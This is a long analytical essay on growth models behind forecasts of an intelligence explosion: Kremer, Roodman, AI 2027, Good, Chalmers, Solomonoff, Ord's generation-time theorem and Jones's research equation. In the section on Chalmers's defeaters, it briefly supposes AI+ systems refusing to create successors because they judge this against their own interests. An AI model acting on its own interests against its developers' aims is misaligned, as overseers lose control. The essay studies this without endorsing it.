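dL/dt = B·((1 − α)/α)·L²

This is the power equation with r = 2, and it predicts infinite growth at a finite date only because the two feedbacks are combined. If the population were fixed, technology would grow exponentially, and if technology were fixed, the population would stay constant.

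Kremer's model predicts that the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, a prediction that does not depend on the date when growth becomes infinite. He found that this had been true for most of history. This is better evidence than the fit of a curve, because a theory of invention led him to the pattern. The model also suggests that the pattern ended because families began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output from better technology no longer led to extra people.

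Its treatment of inventors is less convincing. Many important inventions came from particular places and periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China or England during the Industrial Revolution, while much larger populations elsewhere invented little, so a constant number of inventions per million people is at best an average over very long periods.

### Roodman and the world economy

Output per person rose along with population after 1800, so total output may have followed an even steeper curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output between AD 1 and 1973 followed a quadratic hyperbola, in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the years left before the predicted date. This corresponds to an exponent r of 1.5, which is lower than for population, even though output rises faster near the end, because the final rise is spread over a longer time.

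In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to gross world product, the total output of all countries, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, random events such as plagues and inventions push the economy off its path, and each disturbance affects all later growth. Most earlier fits had drawn a smooth curve and treated every deviation as measurement error. Because these events are random, Roodman's model produces a range of possible futures. Output becomes infinite in nearly all of them, and the median date is 2047.

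Roodman took this result to mean that if the long-run pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion is likely, most plausibly through AI, though output would not become infinite. He also saw the tendency to explode as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, and so could collapse as well as take off. Growth in recent decades, he found, had been slower than his model would have predicted from the earlier record.

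That last finding deserves more weight than the date. World output departed from the hyperbola at about the same time as population growth slowed, as Kremer's mechanism would predict. But the output and population records are not independent. For most of the past 12,000 years, historians have no direct data on output and estimate it largely by multiplying population by an assumed income close to subsistence. The choice of a hyperbola is also open to question, since Robin Hanson fitted world output better with a few successive exponentials. Roodman's result is a good reason to take accelerating growth seriously, but not to expect anything in particular in 2047.

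### The shrinking doublings of AI 2027

A similar curve appeared in *AI 2027*, one of the most widely read AI forecasts of 2025. The AI Futures Project published the scenario that April, with a model of when AI systems would become superhuman programmers. One version of the model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. It allowed for both exponential growth and a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

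If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

T·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the previous one, AI systems would be able to complete tasks of any length after ten times the first doubling time, T. If T is four and a half months, this would happen in less than four years. The curve is another form of the power equation, in which each doubling time is the previous one divided by 2^(r−1). A 10 percent reduction corresponds to an r of about 1.15.

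| Increase in task length | Time if every doubling takes T | Time if each doubling takes 10 percent less |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10T | 6.5T |
| A millionfold | 20T | 8.8T |
| A billionfold | 30T | 9.6T |
| Infinite | Never | 10T |

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the faster curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Suppose present systems can manage tasks only a thousandth as long as the forecaster believes, so they need a millionfold improvement instead of a thousandfold one. The table shows that this would delay the result by 2.3T, compared with 10T on an ordinary exponential. Wherever AI systems start, they reach the target within 10T. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the shape of the curve, since it hardly changes even when its main measurement is wrong by a factor of a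 thousand.

Titotal also argued that neither the data nor the forecasters' reasons supported this particular shape, and that the curve fitted the past badly. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the ten doublings before the current one must have taken almost 19 times the current doubling time, nearly twice as long as on a steady exponential.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that the critique had found real errors, and the team corrected some. He continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth. An AI system that is as good as skilled people at tasks of every length has, on this measure, an infinite task length. If such a system is possible, task length must reach infinity at some finite date, which exponential growth never does. The forecasters also thought that moving from one-week to two-week tasks might require fewer new skills than moving from one-hour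 to two-hour tasks.

This is a good argument that a steady exponential cannot hold forever, but it doesn't show that the doubling times have already begun to shrink, or how fast. If each is 10 percent shorter than the last, the equation predicts infinite growth at 10T; if each is 2 percent shorter, it does so at 50T. The reply doesn't answer Titotal's objection, because nobody has measured the rate that determines the date.

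Within nine months of the first forecast, the forecasters replaced their model with the AI Futures Model, by Lifland, Halstead, Kastner and Kokotajlo. It relates task length to computing power and research effort instead of extending it directly over time, but still allows later doublings to become easier. On its release, it put the full automation of programming roughly three years later than the earlier model had, mainly because they expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

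### What defenders mean by a singularity

The economists Hakenes and Irmen reject all such models on principle. Sandberg quotes their view that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, and cannot have started from nothing at any finite date in the past. The first condition rules out r above 1 and the second rules out r below 1, which leaves only the exponential, where r is exactly 1. Curves with r below 1 fail because, traced backwards, they fall to zero at a definite time. If knowledge now grows 5 percent a year and r = 0.5, for example, all knowledge would have begun 40 years ago.

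The argument is decisive only if a growth equation must hold for all time, and Sandberg sees no reason to require this. Like Solomonoff and Ord, he takes a prediction of infinite growth at a finite date as a sign that the equation will stop applying before then, because some factor it omits will become important. Von Foerster seems to have understood his formula this way. The magazine Time reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population, and *A Compact Mathematical Model* interprets his paper as a prediction that a pattern of many centuries was about to end. His paper proposed holding the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, and the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

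On this reading, the prediction was correct, but it gave little information about when the pattern would end or what would follow. Collapse, a plateau and slower growth would all have confirmed it. A defender can be more specific by naming the factor that the equation leaves out. If growth can never exceed some maximum rate m, the equation must fail at least 1/((r − 1)·m) years before the date at which it predicts infinite growth. A human population can hardly sustain growth above about 4 percent a year, even with very large families. With r = 2, von Foerster's formula therefore had to fail by about 2002.

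The same calculation shows how much growth can occur before an equation fails. World population only about doubled between 1960 and the end of the century. Suppose the task lengths in the *AI 2027* curve first double in four and a half months and can never double in less than one month. The curve then fails about ten months before the date when it reaches infinity, but only after about 14 doublings, an increase of more than 16,000-fold. Ord argues more generally that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good model earlier than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level. The level it reaches depends on the shortest possible doubling time, which is not in the growth equation.

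## What must hold for machines that design their successors to keep growth going?

In Kremer's model, population grew faster as it got larger because more people meant more inventors. In forecasts of machine intelligence, AI systems that design better AI systems take the inventors' place. I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965, and later writers worked out what it assumes about the size of each improvement and the time it takes.

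### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He expected that first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, but he would not guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this growth through self-improvement perhaps the best-known form of the singularity hypothesis.

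Good's first step follows almost directly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If the best machine people can build is ultraintelligent, it designs better than they do, so it can build a machine better than itself. The next step needs a further assumption, because the definition compares the machine only with people. The new machine may be more intelligent than the old one without being a much better designer.

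The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large organizations design computers. A machine could outperform each of ten thousand engineers and still design worse computers than all of them working together. Solomonoff allowed for this by treating a machine as capable as one human and a machine as capable as the whole computer science community as separate milestones, about ten years apart.

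### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
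3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are events or choices that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The timing is loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

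He gives two main arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it. And since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Having children is not, and neither is brain emulation, because improving an emulation only makes it a closer copy of the brain. The premise looks stronger now than in 2010 because the leading AI systems come from machine learning, not brain emulation.

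The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose people create a system 10 percent more intelligent than they are. If intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems rise in the same proportion, this system can create a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. With human intelligence set at 1, the levels are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, a constant growth factor of 1.1. Chalmers calls the assumption that intelligence and design ability rise together in this way the proportionality thesis, and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

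He first defines a significant improvement as a fixed difference in intelligence, then suggests using a ratio instead. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 990 generations when each adds a tenth of the human level, but only 49 when each multiplies intelligence by 1.1.

The thesis requires only that one type of system can keep producing better systems of the same type until it reaches AI++. This makes the argument much harder to dismiss by pointing to the limits of physics, which may lie far beyond a hundred times the human level.

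The argument also doesn't strictly need a measure of intelligence. Chalmers replaces intelligence with any ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. Programming ability could then explode, along with any other ability that rises with it. But forecasters would have to show that the abilities they care about rise with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

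### When better successors are not enough

Even if machines keep designing better successors forever, the total improvement can be small. In the table, the first successor is 10 percent better than its designer, and each later gain is a fixed percentage smaller than the one before.

| Shrinkage of the gain per generation | Level after 50 generations (start = 1) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | None |
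| 1 percent | 45 | About 17,000 |
| 10 percent | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 50 percent | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In every row, each successor is more intelligent than its designer, but in the last two rows the improvements add up to very little. The 50 percent row is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, with successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent.

The limit exists because the percentage gains have a finite sum. Gains that start at 10 percent and shrink by a tenth each generation add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which equals 1. A growth factor of 1 + g is smaller than e^g for any positive gain g, so the product of all the factors must be smaller than e, or about 2.7. For capability to grow without limit, the gains must have an infinite sum, which is possible even if they shrink. Gains of 10 percent, then 10/2 percent, 10/3 percent, 10/4 percent and so on have an infinite sum, but they take about 6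 × 10¹⁹ generations to multiply the starting level by 100.

Gains shrink in this way if design ability rises slightly less than in proportion to intelligence. Suppose a system 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor only 9 percent more intelligent than itself. If design ability keeps rising as the same power of intelligence, the process levels off at about 2.7 times the human level. To pass 100 times the human level, design ability has to rise by at least 9.8 percent with each 10 percent rise in intelligence.

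This calculation assumes that each system's intelligence determines the best successor it can design, regardless of existing designs. Real engineers usually start from an existing design and add to it. If each generation adds an improvement proportional to the square root of its own ability, starting at 10 percent, capability never stops growing. It passes 100 times the human level after about 180 generations, when the gain per generation has fallen to 1 percent. Growth can therefore continue without the proportionality thesis, but reaching that level takes nearly four times as many generations as it would if the thesis held.

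Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle in the structure of intelligence itself, but he expects the gains to grow, if anything. He argues that Alan Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a small lead in ability can matter a great deal when a field is new. It is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of AI systems, whose predecessors will already have found the best ideas within their reach. A rising growth factor would also require the computer to have made Turing's successors smarter by a larger margin than Turing's own lead over the average person, and the example does not show that it did.

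### What could stop a system that is able to improve itself?

Chalmers separates obstacles to having these abilities from defeaters, which prevent systems from using them. Diminishing returns are one obstacle. Another would be an upper limit to intelligence close to the human level, which he thinks unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. People might also be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. And rapid growth in one ability, such as programming, might not improve other important abilities.

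Chalmers divides the possible obstacles, which he calls defeaters, into circumstances and motives. The circumstances include disasters, such as a global war or a nanotechnology accident, and shortages of energy or money, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. As for motives, people may not want to build AI+, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems may also refuse to create successors, either because they were designed to refuse or because they conclude that it would not be in their interests.

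Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to stop machines from creating their successors. A defender might answer that a single AI+ determined to create successors is enough. Chalmers agrees if it is the first AI+, but earlier AI+ systems may be able to block a later one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise considers that political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration. If progress still depends on more computing power, barriers short of a ban can also slow it, because even small delays in deploying AI systems will reduce the revenue that pays for that power. Chalmers's argument therefore supports a claim about what machines could do, but predicting when they will do it requires further assumptions about what people will allow and pay for.

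### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff worked out a date 25 years before Chalmers wrote. In his model, people spend money on artificial computer scientists, which help make computers cheaper, so the same money buys more artificial computer scientists.

Let c be the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at time zero. R is the rate of spending. The equations are

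dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the computing power that the year's spending buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or 0.1733.

To combine them, write the second equation as dx/dt = A·c·x and divide the first by it. The x cancels:

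dc/dx = R / (A·c)

Multiplying both sides by c and integrating from the starting point gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)·(x − 1)

Solving this for R·x and putting the result into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date T because its growth rate increases with c². T is the integral of 1/[A·(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 to infinity, which is finite.

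| R | T printed by Solomonoff (years) | T by direct integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His printed values are all 0.10 to 0.13 years too high. The errors don't affect his forecast, which he rounded to 11 years.

R is 1 when one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff counted from the time when ten thousand brain-equivalent machines would cost $100 million, about 2025 on his hardware assumptions. With spending of $10 million a year, R is 0.1 and the model reaches infinity 11 years later, in about 2036.

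He expected a community at least 100 times as large as the human one, though not an infinite one. He compared this to a century of inventions, from relativity to the large digital computer, arriving in a single year. The next table shows what his equation requires along the way.

| Size of community (c) | Years after the start | Time for computing cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
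| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks |

By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, six weeks before the model's growth becomes infinite, the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks. Solomonoff recognized that this continued fall in cost was the critical assumption. He wrote that the cost had kept falling only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and that he had "only a faith" in technologies not yet discovered.

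### Solomonoff's starting point in 2026

His hardware forecast of ten thousand machines for $100 million, or $10,000 per brain, was fairly good. At the chip prices Epoch AI recorded for late 2025, $10,000 bought nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 18 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and a little under a fifth of Kurzweil's.

Spending has been far higher than Solomonoff imagined. The roughly $60 billion spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 corresponds to an R of about 2,400. At that rate, his equation reaches infinity within about six weeks, or within three months if spending is adjusted for inflation since 1985. This hasn't happened, and the simplest explanation is that the machines are not yet equal to computer scientists, so adding them does not increase c as the model assumes. The equation may also be wrong in assuming that extra research effort makes computers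 cheaper immediately.

Solomonoff expected trouble with the first of these because the general theory of problem solving, which he considered the critical bottleneck, might not arrive until 2035. He then allowed five to ten years for machines that could read English and improve themselves, and a few more for human-level ability in some fields. If "a few" means about ten, his estimates put the hundredfold community anywhere between 2022 and 2076, and the often-repeated hardware dates reflect only one scenario in his forecast.

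After the paper was final, he also added that he might have underestimated the cost of a brain-equivalent machine by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, which would roughly cancel the first error. His reason was that the parts of one large machine can share information far better than separate scientists can.

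### Faster machines and smarter machines

Solomonoff's machines accelerate progress by becoming more numerous. Another version, which Ord and Chalmers both trace to him, makes each machine faster. If computers double in speed after two years of research, and the researchers themselves run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

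2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years the machines are infinitely fast, even if they are no more intelligent than at the start. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also separates the two. But the two explosions reinforce each other. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence become infinite within the same four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop this, though perhaps only at a level far beyond human abilities.

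In the speed explosion, growth becomes infinite because each generation takes half as long as the last. If every generation took two years, the 10 percent gain in intelligence would never make growth infinite. Ord generalized this observation in August 2026.

### Ord's theorem on generation times

AI systems improve in steps, whereas differential equations treat improvement as continuous. Developers design a system, build it and then use it to design the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short for us to hear, and a continuous model works well enough, but a step in AI can take months or years.

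Write Aₙ for capability after n generations and Tₙ for the time the nth generation takes. Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ….
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at every date. If the generation times have a finite sum but Aₙ has a limit, capability stays below that limit however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and Aₙ grows without limit, infinitely many generations take place before some finite date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

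Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If every generation takes six months, or if generation times approach six months, growth never becomes infinite, however large the improvements are. Generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, even though they also shrink to zero.

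A minimum generation time makes a singularity much harder to reach than the differential equations imply. When the continuous model dA/dt = A² runs in steps of fixed length, it grows as a double exponential instead of reaching infinity in finite time. In discrete models with a shortest possible generation, all growth faster than exponential stays finite at any given time, while only a narrow range of continuous models grow that fast without reaching a singularity.

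We can't tell from the theorem which kind of growth is faster in practice. Of two examples Ord gives, the one without a singularity would surely seem more explosive to anyone living through both. In that example, capability starts at 1, each generation multiplies it by 2 to the power of its present level, and the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After four generations and 2.1 units of time, capability is a number with more than 600 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the other example, successive generations add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01. Capability becomes infinite after about 100.6 units of time, but halfway to that point it has risen by less than 70.

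### Why the doubling time can mislead

Forecasters usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a generation with the size of its improvement. Ord's formula is

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor)

A one-year generation with a growth factor of 2 has the same doubling time as a two-year generation with a growth factor of 4, but it lets improvements feed into later ones twice as often.

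Suppose each generation takes six months and capability grows by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, each the square of the last. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to six weeks and to about three weeks, and it continues towards zero. Even so, five years contain only ten generations, and capability is finite after every one of them. A forecaster looking only at the doubling times might mistakenly predict that capability would become infinite within a year or so.

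A steady fall in the doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will become infinite at a finite date. If each generation of machines improves on the last by a finite amount, the curve in *AI 2027*, with its shrinking doubling times, can reach infinity only if generations also become arbitrarily short.

### From a human pace to a machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He thinks it more plausible that they fall to some minimum while each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor.

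Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops rising and capability grows exponentially again, now at the pace of machines. Eventually further improvements run out, and capability levels off towards a plateau.

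Suppose Solomonoff's model is changed so that the cost of computing can never halve in less than a year. The community then follows his original curve for about eight years, until it is four times its starting size. From then on the cost falls exponentially, and the community no longer reaches infinite size in a finite time. But it still reaches 100 times its starting size after 13.7 years, instead of 10.9, so ruling out the infinity in this way delays the forecast of a hundredfold increase by less than three years.

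A forecast of very fast change also doesn't require any of these accelerating curves. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, a year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The curve would have the same shape on a compressed time scale.

### Which steps resist shortening?

The minimum generation time depends on what has to happen between one AI system and the next, and Ord estimates that it ranges from seconds to decades. An AI system can take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. It takes months to design a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It would take decades to replace extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips.

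The short loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find better ways to use its existing abilities, but the model itself stays the same. Developers have to return to the slower steps to keep improving the system.

#### Training runs

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this objection, along with the cost of experiments. They accept that training an AI system from scratch takes months, but think workarounds are possible. For example, an AI system might find ways to train its successor faster. If every successor did the same, the time between generations would keep falling. Ord agrees that this could start an acceleration, but expects training times to reach a minimum before long.

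In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how much retraining would delay such an explosion. If training runs last 100 days when the explosion begins, retraining makes it take about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. According to a summary by Forethought, the research group that published the note, Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining will not stop software progress from accelerating.

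The growth factor determines how much these delays matter. With a growth factor of 1.1, Chalmers's argument needs 49 generations, which would take more than 13 years at 100 days per generation and about four years at 30 days. To multiply capability by 100 within a year, each generation would have to improve it by a factor of about 3.5 with 100-day training runs, or 1.5 with 30-day runs. So a sudden explosion requires either large improvements in each generation or training runs much shorter than a month.

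#### Experiments

An AI researcher can think faster than a human and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that this applies even to purely digital researchers, who will need larger and larger experiments, and more strongly to experiments in the physical world.

Computer time limits how much AI systems can speed up the design of their successors. Suppose a generation takes six months, with three months of thinking and programming and three months of computer time. If AI systems do the thinking and programming instantly, the generation still takes three months, so the pace only doubles. If computer time were a tenth of the total, the pace could increase at most tenfold. To go further, the systems must learn as much from less computing, or somebody must provide more computers.

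According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, some of the best evidence against acceleration is that better algorithms may require more computing power for experiments, and that some may bring gains only in larger training runs. If so, the waiting time will not shrink as AI systems improve unless the supply of computers also grows.

#### Chips

More computers require more chips, and *From AGI to ASI* says that no one can speed up chip manufacture without limit, because it involves physical work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more optimistic about this step. AI already helps engineers design chips, and it could speed up progress in robotics, which could then automate chip production. These changes might shorten the loop by a large factor, but they do not show that anyone could build and equip a factory in the two weeks that Solomonoff's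 curve eventually allows.

Eth and Davidson argue that AI could improve very quickly through better software alone. The generation time would then no longer include making more chips, which is the slowest loop. But all further growth would have to come from better use of the same machines, so the gains from software must not dwindle.

#### Data

AI systems also need new data to learn new tasks. One objection is that learning each job would take millions of records of people doing it, which developers would need years or decades to collect. Forethought examines this and other possible data shortages in an article, and doubts that they would stop an explosion from accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes pretraining data, where better filtering seems to bring a one-time gain, from the practice tasks on which later models train, which AI systems could help design.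 These tasks suit an accelerating loop better than records of human work, because their supply can keep pace with the machines.

Ord proposes that leading AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders could then see whether the time between one AI system and its successor was shrinking from months to weeks. They can't tell from a graph of capability alone whether faster progress comes from shorter generations or from larger improvements in each generation.

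## Does research get harder faster than machines get better at it?

How much each AI system improves on its predecessor depends partly on how hard the next improvement is to find. If every advance makes the next one harder to find, machines have to become better researchers to keep the same pace. Economists studied this problem in human research long before anyone applied it to AI, and several recent models of self-improving AI borrow an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

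### Jones's equation

In the form that Ord gives, the equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and corresponds to knowledge, W, in the simpler models. L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity.

The exponent λ allows for duplication of effort. Jones's model does not let λ exceed 1, because people who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

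The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect on a technology that initially grows at 5 percent a year.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
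|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 17 years | 23 years | 33 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |

Only the first row describes exponential growth. The simple proportional model, dW/dt = kW, is the special case in which β is zero and the number of researchers is constant. For any positive β, a constant number of researchers produces slower than exponential growth.

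Technology has nevertheless grown roughly exponentially for long periods. According to Ord, Jones suggested that better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that this growing population kept technology growing exponentially. In the equation, the growth rate of A is constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

If λ/β is 0.5, for example, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent. The constant k in the simple model then depends on how fast the workforce grows, so a forecaster who extends the exponential also assumes that the workforce will keep growing. Research gets harder faster under Rescher's logarithmic law than under Jones's equation, because the effort needed for each further first-rate finding rises exponentially instead of following a power law.

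### How much harder did it get to improve chips?

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb looked for this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of particular technologies with the research effort behind them, which they estimated from spending. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, fell eighteen-fold in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held during those years only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

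Research productivity has also fallen in other fields. Thorstad cites a study of medicine, which found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, developed countries raised research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought little more than half as much growth as before.

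The eighteen-fold fall has to be weighed against how much chips improved. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while research effort doubled only about four times. Ideas did get harder to find, as each doubling of the transistor count needed about 14 percent more research effort than the last. But chips improved much faster than research effort grew, so λ/β for chips was about 5.

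This ratio probably overstates what researchers alone contributed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that Bloom and his colleagues measured all research spending, including equipment, and that the ratio would be lower if only labour increased.

### Replacing researchers with machines

Once AI systems can do all the research on their own software, the number of researchers depends on the technology they are improving. Let C be the computing power available to run them and A the efficiency of their software. If the software needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

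L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of A is δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β). With fixed computing power, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson explain the condition with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings speed up so much that efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less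 than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down when it needs more.

Software can improve quickly even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which λ/β is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

In this model, AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. Ord regards it as a kind of lower bound, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, and the fastest path presumably involves both.

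Writers on this question use the letter r for two quantities. Eth and Davidson, like many others who estimate the returns to research, use it for the ratio λ/β. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the power equation dW/dt = k·W^r. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can be far apart. For chips, with λ at 1, the ratio is about 5 and the exponent about 1.8. The r in the formula for the date of infinite growth, t* = 1/((r − 1)·g), is the exponent. Using the ratio for chips would make the time until that date about five times too short. Below, r always means the exponent.

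### Estimates for AI software

Forecasters can't observe λ or β directly, but they can infer the ratio λ/β from past growth. If AI software has improved at a steady rate, the ratio is that rate divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed the methods for doing this in 2024. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they found that λ may exceed β, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

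Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months. Their figure is a compromise between the eight months suggested by studies of the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level and the four months suggested by studies of the cost of running one. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. If so, λ would be greater than β in their model, and progress would accelerate.

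Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio in two ways. They first measured effort by the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values above and below 1.

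Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the ideas that language models take from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Staff had been growing at a rate of 0.85 a year, spending on computing at 1.3, and the efficiency of language model training at 1.1. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research costs, so effort grew at about 1.15 a year and λ/β comes to 0.96. If staff were the only input, λ/β would be 1.3, so whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on whether computing power counts as research effort.

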